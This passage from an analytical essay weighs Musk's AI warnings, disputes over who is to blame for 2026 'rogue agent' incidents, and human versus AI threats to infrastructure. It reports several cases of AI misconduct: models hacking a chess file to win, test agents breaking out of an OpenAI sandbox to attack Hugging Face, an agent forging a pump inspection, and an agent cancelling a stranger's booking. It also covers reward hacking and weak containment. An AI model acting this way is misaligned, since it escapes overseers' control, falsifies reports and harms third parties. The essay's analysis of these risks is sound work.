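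In his posts that autumn, Musk made new claims but gave no new reasons for them. On 19 October he predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him. "One-shot" is a gaming term for beating an opponent with a single attack. A system that persuasive would be a serious danger in a control room because it could talk an operator into opening a valve. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he offered no evidence that such a system exists.

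### Which claims come with reasons

Musk argues that AI will exceed human ability. He told the governors that a DeepMind program had crushed the world's best Go player when some people had thought that was 20 years away, and in 2026 he pointed to breakthroughs arriving almost every week. Such trends are decent evidence of the direction of progress, but his dates are less reliable. In October 2024 he expected AI to match any human within a year or two and all humans combined about three years after that, in 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he expected it to pass the sum of human intelligence in around five years, in 2031.

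On 22 November 2026, Musk posted that superintelligence had already arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk didn't identify the model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that nobody yet has a car that can drive itself in all conditions. Both may have a point, because a system can be far better than people at mathematics and still be worse at driving. But without a definition of superintelligence, it is hard to say what would prove Musk wrong.

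Musk argues by analogy that people will lose control of AI. He told The Economist that if AI comes to exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed chimpanzees, it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge. But chimpanzees didn't design humans, choose what humans learned or test them before letting them out, and people can do all of that with AI, though imperfectly. The main question is whether those advantages would survive a very large gap in intelligence, and the analogy doesn't help to answer it. People could also lose control of AI without suffering a crime. Musk himself thinks that people will probably lose control and that things will probably turn out well.

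Musk gives two arguments that AI may do harm. The portfolio story describes how it could happen, and the race between companies is a reason to expect carelessness. His estimate of 10 to 20 per cent doesn't strengthen either argument.

Musk's remedy is the weakest part of his argument. He wants AI to have good values and care about humanity, which few people would dispute, and he thinks the most important thing for safety is that it be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. He believes such an AI will "foster humanity", and he presents this as an intuition from his "biological neural net". His own example counts against it. The AI in the airliner story needs accurate beliefs about markets, flight routes and trigger-happy soldiers, and it uses them to tell a lie. An AI can want to know the truth without telling it or caring who gets hurt, just as a collector curious about a rare beetle may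 either protect it or kill it for display. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk's ideas on the subject "confused at best", which seems fair on this point.

### The missing comparison with human criminals

Musk does not compare AI with human criminals in any of these remarks. He has compared it with nuclear weapons, and he told the governors that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed some people but did not threaten civilisation as a whole. In the 2017 posts he ranked North Korea low among the threats to civilisation, but that ranking concerns a government with nuclear weapons, not individual criminals.

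Musk did talk about human attackers on the same afternoon as the airliner story, when a governor asked him about cybersecurity. He said that one of the biggest risks with self-driving cars was "somebody achieving a fleet-wide hack", and gave the example of a hacker sending every Tesla in the country to Rhode Island as a prank. He called preventing such hacks his top security concern at Tesla and said cars need a button that cuts the link to the company's servers and that no software can override. The button would also work against a rogue AI, but he didn't make that connection or say whether he thought a human or an AI was more likely to attack the fleet.

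### A warning from a man who builds AI

Musk warns that AI could kill everyone, and he also builds it. When he gave his estimate in Riyadh, xAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion. It is now part of SpaceX, which Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). The same article reports that he mocked this customer for possibly creating the superintelligence it fears. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". OpenAI (2024) claims that in autumn 2017, a few months after he called for regulators, he demanded majority ownership and "absolute control" of a for-profit OpenAI. OpenAI was his opponent in a lawsuit and had its own reasons to publish this claim.

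Musk explained around 2017 that he had tried to sound the alarm about AI with no effect, so he would "try to help develop it in a way that's good". In the 2026 interview, he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had a near-monopoly on AI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic, and Musk now concedes that his actions "really accelerated AI", although he hadn't meant them to. He said that since every option seemed to speed up progress, he could be sad about it or "join the club".

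Musk can consistently believe that the AI race is dangerous, that nobody can stop it, and that it would go better with him in it. But the third belief needs evidence, and his own history is evidence against it. If he were in the race for safety's sake, we would expect xAI to be unusually careful. But thezvi reports that xAI's safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling safety teams powerless and saying that safety is "everyone's job" at the company.

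All this is a good reason to doubt Musk's judgment about his own role, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, just as a doctor's smoking isn't evidence about whether cigarettes cause cancer. A frightening account of AI's power can help to sell it, and a cheerful forecast can help to sell shares, so a suspicious listener could use Musk's motives to dismiss either. He also compared AI to a demon more than a year before OpenAI launched, when he had no AI company of his own to promote.

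Doubts about Musk matter most where he asks people to take his word, as with the 10 to 20 per cent estimate and truth-seeking AI. They matter much less for the airliner story, because anyone who knows how airlines plan routes can check whether a hacked server could send a passenger jet over a war zone.

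## The case that the fault lies with developers, not with a rogue machine

In Musk's airliner story, the hedge fund gives its software one instruction, to make money, and no limits on how. Musk tells it as a warning about AI, but it could equally be about a negligent hedge fund. On that reading, software pursues the objective people give it, within any limits they set, and whoever leaves out a necessary limit is responsible for the failure.

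An October 2026 essay on the "WarGames problem", named after the 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game, argues that only humans go rogue. Its main example is a chess program that looks beyond the board. An ordinary chess program can't do this, but one could if its programmers let it run commands on the computer that hosts the game and still told it only to win. Editing the file that records the position would then be another available move, and a good one when the program was losing. An article on the digital newsstand Magzter describes a similar case, a study in which AI models that were about to lose at chess hacked the computer to win. A defender of the essay's view would say that whoever set up the match had given the models too much access.

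The forged pump inspection fits the same description. An investigator could blame the impossible target and the missing countersignature without attributing a motive to the agent.

### The door at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn security flaws into working attacks. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) explains that the company ran the models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but without the safety filters that would have stopped them from hacking. Nothing therefore prevented them from trying to break out. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* adds that 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, the same problem as in the water utility case. In *The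 AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open".

OpenAI also seems to have had warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, compares this to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for a fuel tank that could catch fire in a rear collision. If the report is right, OpenAI can't easily call the break-in unforeseeable.

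Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, goes further. He told *Fortune* that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the incidents were "totally preventable", and that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The last two claims may well be fair, but the first is too strong, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is true only if "asked" covers anything that might raise a score, in which case every reward-hacking system does what its developers asked, even when its behaviour astonishes them.

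The essay in Social Europe makes a more careful version of the claim. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether the system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By that standard, it argues, the agents were obeying when they broke in, since they broke containment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. Yet the essay also reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered it "unethical", which looks very much like passing the test. One could answer that this objection came from training and so wasn't the agents' own, but then the developers are also responsible for training that failed to give the other agents the same objection.

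### LeCun on the wish to dominate

LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. In his view, that impulse comes from living in hierarchies, not from intelligence. Chimpanzees and wolves have it, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He also pointed out that politicians often give orders to staff who are smarter than they are.

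In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues that the word "goal" misleads people because it covers two different things. An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist in every setting and are tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and the system has no self to preserve.

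This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to resent their makers, but a weaker one to Omohundro and Bostrom, who never relied on resentment. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, points out that even animals often dominate others as a means to something else, such as food or mates. To answer this objection, LeCun would have to show that a system without a drive for power also has no use for power.

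Boudry's distinction is more useful here, because a system with a short-lived, local goal has little reason to plan a takeover, though it might still falsify an inspection. The comparison with a politician's staff is also only partly reassuring, since clever staff sometimes file false expense claims.

In October 2026, LeCun still said that he didn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. According to Constantin, he attributed them to bad sandboxes and poor oversight and did not invoke evolution. He also has a company to promote. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that it builds a different kind of AI, which he believes will replace the language models his rivals sell.

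### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more moderate argument that is easier to apply to a waterworks. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools, and contrasts this view with the habit of treating AI as "a separate species". Narayanan later told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects of more capable AI on the world, good or bad, will take decades because so many bottlenecks stand in the way. If so, a water company would connect AI agents to its pumps slowly, and engineers, insurers and inspectors would have time to learn from small failures before large ones happened.

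That reassurance doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident, which happened in a developer's own test, before anything had been sold to a cautious customer. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover a company's internal use of its models. Not all customers are cautious, either. According to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), the government of the United Arab Emirates has announced that agents will run half of its public sector, although this will be much harder to do than to announce.

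In September, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which also explains how new evidence has changed their views on AI safety. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they deny that the problem is just a matter of applying "30-year-old security methods" to a new domain. They write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that control will keep up with more capable systems only if companies invest in research, turn it into usable tools and reorganise themselves so that staff use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can happen. They are more concerned than LeCun, who has zero concerns, although they largely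 agree with him about what went wrong in July.

### How "rogue" can excuse a company

Critics of the word "rogue" think it shifts blame from the developer to the machine. Bengio called the Hugging Face break-in a wake-up call about agents willing to cheat and deceive. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that it is a category error to call an agent reckless. She argued that software has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose, and that if it deceives people, this is evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says talk of autonomy and intent is "a convenient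 framing" for OpenAI because it lets the company avoid responsibility and makes its product look extremely powerful.

Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so helps to advertise them. She finds it in OpenAI's own disclosure, which she reads as an apology that "doubles as an advertisement", though she doesn't think OpenAI staged the break-in. In an article from the Brussels university VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms makes a similar complaint about a podcaster who described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". She says OpenAI encouraged that framing.

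The choice of word has practical consequences. If a dosing pump fails because of a defect, investigators ask who designed, tested and approved it, and who pays. For an agent, the same questions lead to its permissions, test records and contract terms. Klonick proposes similarly ordinary remedies: compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability to third parties. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". Bessent also told Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability.

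Klonick contrasts her list with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She thinks the bill treats the problem as a model that is too powerful, when the problem was a careless company. But the bill overlaps with her list more than she suggests, because it would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is the first thing she asks for.

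Calling an AI "rogue" does not have to excuse anyone, because a system can be dangerous and its developers still be at fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses "gone rogue" for agents that acted without any human's knowledge or approval, which implies nothing about motive or blame. Krueger wrote in a Fortune article both that rogue AI is already here and that prosecutors should consider charging the people who build such systems with endangerment.

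### Limits nobody thought to write

The developers' critics say a limit was missing, but the obvious reply is that some limit always will be. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of an agent booking places at a gym. The gym's software displayed restrictions to human visitors but didn't enforce them, so the agent booked further ahead than it should have. When its user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled someone else's reservation. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have prevented this, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

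If an agent can choose among 40 actions at each step, there are about 10,000 trillion possible ten-step routes, too many for anyone to review individually. The rules therefore have to be general, such as "don't harm third parties", and the agent has to recognise when one applies. In CSIRO's other example, agents in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were told they were in a simulation but were mistakenly given access to real systems. An agent that has been misinformed about which companies are real can't reliably follow a rule against attacking them.

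Security engineers sensibly recommend listing what an agent may do and forbidding everything else by default, instead of listing what it may not do. A scheduling agent with permission only to read sensor logs, book crews and close work orders could not open a valve, however inventive it was. This would deal with a large part of the danger in infrastructure, and an operator can do it without understanding the model. But it wouldn't have stopped the forgery, because the agent was allowed to close work orders and closed one when it shouldn't have.

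Permissions also go out of date. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although an agent can gain capabilities during a long task and create new risks. He wants each new capability to trigger a new decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

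The reply also makes fault harder to assign. Blaming whoever left out a limit is fair when a competent engineer would have included it, as seems true of OpenAI's sandbox, but it becomes less fair as the route to harm gets stranger. If no competent engineer could have foreseen a harm, then good engineers doing their jobs properly can still release something that hurts people. Such a system is dangerous whether or not it wants anything, though its developer may still have to pay for the harm.

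### The same facts, different forecasts

Much of this quarrel is about how to describe the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio and LeCun can agree that no person ordered it, that the agents were pursuing a test result, and that the sandbox failed. AI safety researchers and security practitioners were looking at the same logs, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment and the practitioners mostly saw a lack of basic precautions. People who agree on the cause can still disagree about what to do. Perfil's columnist points out that LeCun and Bessent share a diagnosis, but LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear, while Bessent concludes that the companies must be held accountable.

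OpenAI expects agents that compromise infrastructure to become more "commonplace" as the technology advances, Khaleej Times reported in November. Aleksandar Valjarevic, who runs the security company HelpAG, disagrees. He says in the same article that "these kinds of things should not be happening" when organisations apply basic controls properly. His company has launched more than 20 agents in six months, gives each a single task and has other agents supervise them. That is sensible practice, but six months without a reported disaster at a company that sells security is modest evidence that such controls are enough.

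If the fault lies almost entirely with developers, serious incidents should happen mostly at careless organisations and become rarer as those organisations copy the careful ones, even while the models improve. Better models should start to cause harm even where competent people had set sensible limits if the systems are dangerous in themselves. We can't tell from the Hugging Face case which explanation is right, because OpenAI combined a very capable model with weak containment. A much more informative case would be an agent that did serious damage at a well-run utility with only the permissions it needed.

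## The case that human attackers are the greater danger to infrastructure

Those who consider human attackers the greater danger rely mainly on the historical record. People have been damaging power grids, waterworks and other critical infrastructure for decades, but by late November 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a case of an AI agent doing so without a person directing it.

Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told CNN that "it's the humans that we need to watch out for" and that AI is "just the tool". In the same CNN story, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike pointed out that the summer's break-ins by AI agents happened in special test conditions. He thinks people are the bigger concern because they are the ones who decide to spy on companies or swindle the public.

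### Who has attacked infrastructure, and why

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, on the Queensland coast in Australia, kept failing for no obvious reason. The culprit was Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the control system and had then failed to get a job with the local council. He sent false commands to the pumping stations for about two months and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. A court sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay about A$13,000 towards the clean-up. Boden was a former insider with no authorised access by then, but he knew the system as well as a current one. His sabotage looked like a string of malfunctions at first, because engineers usually suspect faulty equipment when a pump fails.

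Extortionists want money, and the damage to the public is often a side effect. In May 2021 a gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The gang reached only the office computers, but Colonial shut down its fuel lines for fear that the attack would spread. The company paid $4.4 million, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot also says that a patient died after ransomware forced a German hospital to turn away emergency cases, although German prosecutors later concluded they couldn't prove that the delay killed her.

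The costliest attacks have come from governments. Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The first cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. According to BlueDot, attackers spent more than six months inside the network preparing for a grid attack there that took 30 minutes. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released malicious software called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread around the world through Windows computers that lacked the latest security fixes. It halted the shipping company Maersk for a week and did more than $10 billion of damage in all.

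NotPetya is a slightly awkward example of a human attack. People wrote and released it, but nobody directed it at Maersk, and it probably did more damage outside Ukraine than its makers wanted. It pursued no task and made no plans, so it wasn't a rogue AI. But it shows that people can be fully to blame for an attack without controlling where it spreads.

Saboteurs can also attack infrastructure without computers. On 1 September 2026, attackers used homemade projectiles to short-circuit high-voltage lines near the Jänschwalde coal plant in eastern Germany. Simsek (2026), in *German police probe sabotage attempt on Brandenburg power plant*, reported conflicting accounts of whether anything had exploded. That evening, a short circuit near Cologne knocked out five generating units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid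 sabotage case* reported that the units' owner expected restarting them all to take until the weekend. Police called the second incident "a deliberate act, a crime", according to the Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026).

Neither incident caused a general blackout, because grid operators keep enough in reserve to cover the loss of a major component. The Insider reports that investigators in the west were considering both a foreign state and left-wing extremists as suspects. Ynet's *German power grid hit in suspected sabotage as Russia tensions mount* says that no public evidence tied Moscow to the attack in the east. Earlier in the year, however, anarchists damaged Berlin's power infrastructure and left parts of the city's south-west without electricity for days in freezing weather.

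### Weak passwords at the waterworks

The attacks on small American water systems in the summer of 2026 are perhaps the best evidence for this view, because they seem to have required so little skill. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). They gained access to programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that monitor equipment such as pumps or switch it on and off, and locked the operators out.

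By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and some had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. CISA later said that the attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July (Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

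In MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure says that in Minnesota "exposed controllers and default credentials may have been enough". *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, says most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers were on the open internet with default or weak passwords. It also says there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed four or five decades of postponed maintenance.

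Two groups with links to Iran, which has been at war with the United States since February, claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq, but the FBI didn't blame anyone in its notice. In April, the EPA had warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on the same brand of controller in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Iran was also suspected after hackers heated hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery stores to as high as 49 degrees Celsius, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

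These attacks were frequent but fairly small. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He also warned that poor security could have devastating consequences. The cases show that people regularly attack infrastructure, but someone could accept this evidence and still fear a rare AI catastrophe.

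### Whether an AI has already done it

Mullin also told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" could be responsible for outages at the Federal Aviation Administration, Microsoft and several large banks, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026). The FAA, which runs American air traffic control, had a communications failure on 13 November that grounded flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The other outages occurred within days of it.

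He offered no technical evidence. The aviation inquiry focused on a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas, though investigators hadn't yet worked out exactly why it overloaded the network, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages came from "maintenance and technical changes", and an FBI official saw no sign of malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

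Stuart Russell, who is far more worried about AI than Etzioni, also accepts that it hasn't yet done this kind of damage. He says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that developers are already losing control of their agents, but such events are "so far" happening in cyberspace. He thinks they could easily happen in financial markets too.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Boden's sabotage looked like a technical fault at first, and a utility might well mistake an agent's forged inspection record for a clerical error. A few such cases could already have gone unrecognised, although an AI that blacked out a city would be much harder to miss.

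The November outages also show that comparing criminals with AI leaves out other causes of disruption. Outlook India reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights after the aviation failure, which probably disrupted more people than the July water attacks did. Officials attributed the failure to neither criminals nor AI. An operator deciding what to protect against also has to consider badly planned maintenance.

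### People who use AI as a tool

Human attackers have started to hand much of their work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also said Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. The crime was espionage against organisations that run important systems, rather than an attempt to break those systems.

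An intrusion in Mexico came closer to physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, unknown attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Their victims included the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate, says that the attackers used Claude as the main technical operator and OpenAI's models to analyse the data they collected. They compromised the utility's office network in January, then tried and failed to reach its operational technology from there. Dragos found no sign that they ever reached it.

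The attackers don't seem to have set out to interfere with the water supply. They had told Claude to gather information about the office network. Claude found a server that connected that network to the industrial equipment, recognised what the server was for and singled it out as a valuable target. Dragos says the attackers themselves had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems.

This was still misuse, because people had sent Claude to break in and could have ignored its suggestion. But nobody had told it to look for a way into a city's water controls. Etzioni's description of AI as "just the tool" fits a stolen password better than an AI that suggests the next crime. The episode doesn't show that Claude would have looked for the controls without a criminal in charge, which is the relevant risk with an agent doing honest work.

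CBINEWS reports that later that year, in early July, attackers using an open-source AI agent framework got into government systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They stole data and login details, but the article doesn't mention any physical damage. *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an AND Magazine commentary mostly about rogue agents, describes an FBI alert from 13 November about hackers who use an AI framework to automate break-ins from the first search to the theft of data.

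Attacks under human direction are "much more common" than autonomous ones, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. That is very likely right, although the article gives no count. Dragos made a stronger claim when it wrote about Mexico. It said that nobody had yet observed attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt industrial systems, and that AI models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to such systems. It also complained of "fear and hype" on the subject. Its restraint is more persuasive because Dragos sells protection against attacks on industrial equipment and would have had a commercial reason to exaggerate the AI threat.

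### Spending first on known attackers

The usual conclusion is that operators should deal with the attackers they already have before they prepare for rogue machines. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues that the German saboteurs were a reminder that "low-tech threats can cause much more real-world damage, at least for now". Inglis applies similar priorities to AI itself. He told an interviewer to worry about the ordinary models already on the market, which he compared to a crocodile hidden in the boat, rather than the most advanced ones.

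This is good advice for a small water utility, which has no reason to start with superintelligence while anyone can reach its pumps with a factory password. CISA's list begins with taking controllers off the internet and changing default passwords, which costs little compared with the damage it could prevent. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*, found growing support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to help them.

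But most of the famous cases happened before capable AI agents existed. Boden, the Ukrainian blackouts, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline all came before ChatGPT, so the lack of similar attacks by AI in those years isn't evidence that AI is safer. A fair comparison can only begin around 2025, and even since then few agents have probably held an operator's login at a power station or a waterworks. With so few chances to do harm, we would expect agents to have a clean record whether or not they are trustworthy.

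The past cases are better evidence about the targets than about who will attack them next. They show that a fault in an office network can stop fuel deliveries, that malicious software can spread far beyond its first victim, and that many owners leave basic weaknesses in place for years. An AI agent that searched for water controllers in July would have found the same default passwords that the human attackers found.

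Someone deciding this year's budget would be right to give the July attacks more weight than forecasts of a more dangerous AI, because the attacks have already happened. Dario Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI agents, predicted in his September essay that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that he put the possible losses at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be far worse than NotPetya. Next year's threats may differ from this year's, so the weighting could change.

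### Why the two dangers may grow together

AI also makes human attackers more dangerous, so the risks from people and from AI partly overlap. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* says that criminal misuse of AI "is already here" and that criminals may become faster and harder to stop. CTV News reports that IBM found AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026, though breaching data is much easier than attacking a power station.

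Attacks on physical equipment used to require rare knowledge, which is one reason the Ukrainian operation took so long to prepare. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told CBINEWS that this obscurity had protected industrial systems, but that the knowledge is now available on demand. The Mexican case supports him, since Claude supplied an understanding of industrial systems that the attackers lacked. Dragos says some of the development work Claude did in hours would normally take days or weeks.

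Frenos, another security company, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, while the best American model that anyone can download did so in only 5.2 per cent, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The gap is somewhat reassuring because a company can watch for misuse of a model it runs itself, but not once a criminal has downloaded the model. The plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker wouldn't have. Frenos said the test didn't show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

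So far, better planning hasn't led to much more destruction. The water attackers apparently didn't use AI, the German saboteurs used projectiles, and the intruders in Monterrey had AI but couldn't reach the controls. If AI had already transformed attacks on infrastructure, we would expect to see it in the most damaging cases, and we mostly don't. Attackers may not need AI while default passwords still work. If so, AI will matter more once utilities have fixed them.

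The two risks may also rise at different rates. Skill at breaking into computers makes a model more useful to a criminal and more dangerous if it goes wrong on its own, but whether it goes wrong also depends on how its developers trained it. Progress against one risk wouldn't necessarily reduce the other. A developer could stop a model from cheating on its tasks but leave it willing to help a persuasive thief, or teach it to refuse thieves but fail to stop it from falsifying inspections to meet a deadline.

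The defences also overlap only in part. A strong password and a controller that isn't on the internet would help keep out a foreign hacker, a hacker with Claude and an agent that has escaped from a test. They would not protect against the water utility's scheduling agent, which was already inside. A utility with no AI agents can reasonably spend its whole security budget on keeping people out. One that is about to give an agent an operator's login also has to pay someone to countersign the agent's reports, and should do so before handing over the login.

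## Whether intent, punishment and deterrence apply to an AI

A water utility relies on countersignatures and the threat of prison to stop a control room operator from sabotaging its pumps. An AI agent with the same login can't go to prison, so the law can protect the utility from the agent only if a court can convict somebody else for what the agent does, or if the threat of punishment somehow affects the agent's behaviour.

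### A forbidden act and a guilty mind

To convict someone of a serious crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. An AI agent can carry out the act, but it can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person. The former Australian senator Rex Patrick (2026) can therefore write in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* that AI is "already engaging in criminal activity" but can't go to jail.

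An AI could be a legal person without having a body, as a company is. Legislators made companies legal persons because it was useful for companies to own property, sign contracts and pay fines. They could do the same for AI agents without deciding whether the agents are conscious, but they would still have to define what counts as an agent's intent.

Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he was an assassin and believed his purpose was to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Under English law even slight encouragement can make someone an accessory, so Krook thinks a human friend who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty. But encouragement alone isn't enough, because an accessory must also intend to encourage the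 crime. A chatbot that agrees with almost anything its user types may have nothing resembling that intention.

The agent that forged the pump inspection is a better candidate. If an intention is largely a plan, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, an investigator could look for one in the agent's logs, for example by checking what it did when its first method failed. A program that is trying to get a locked file will look for another way in, whereas one that came across the file by accident has no particular reason to try again. Trying again wouldn't prove that the agent has a mind, but juries infer intent from the same kind of behaviour because they can't see into human minds either.

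### Agents that hire people

Krook is mainly concerned about agents that hire people to do what software can't. An agent with a payment card can already do this through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. On a newer site, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. An agent could use the same method to get a van, a storage unit and a driver, and no one involved would need to know what they were for.

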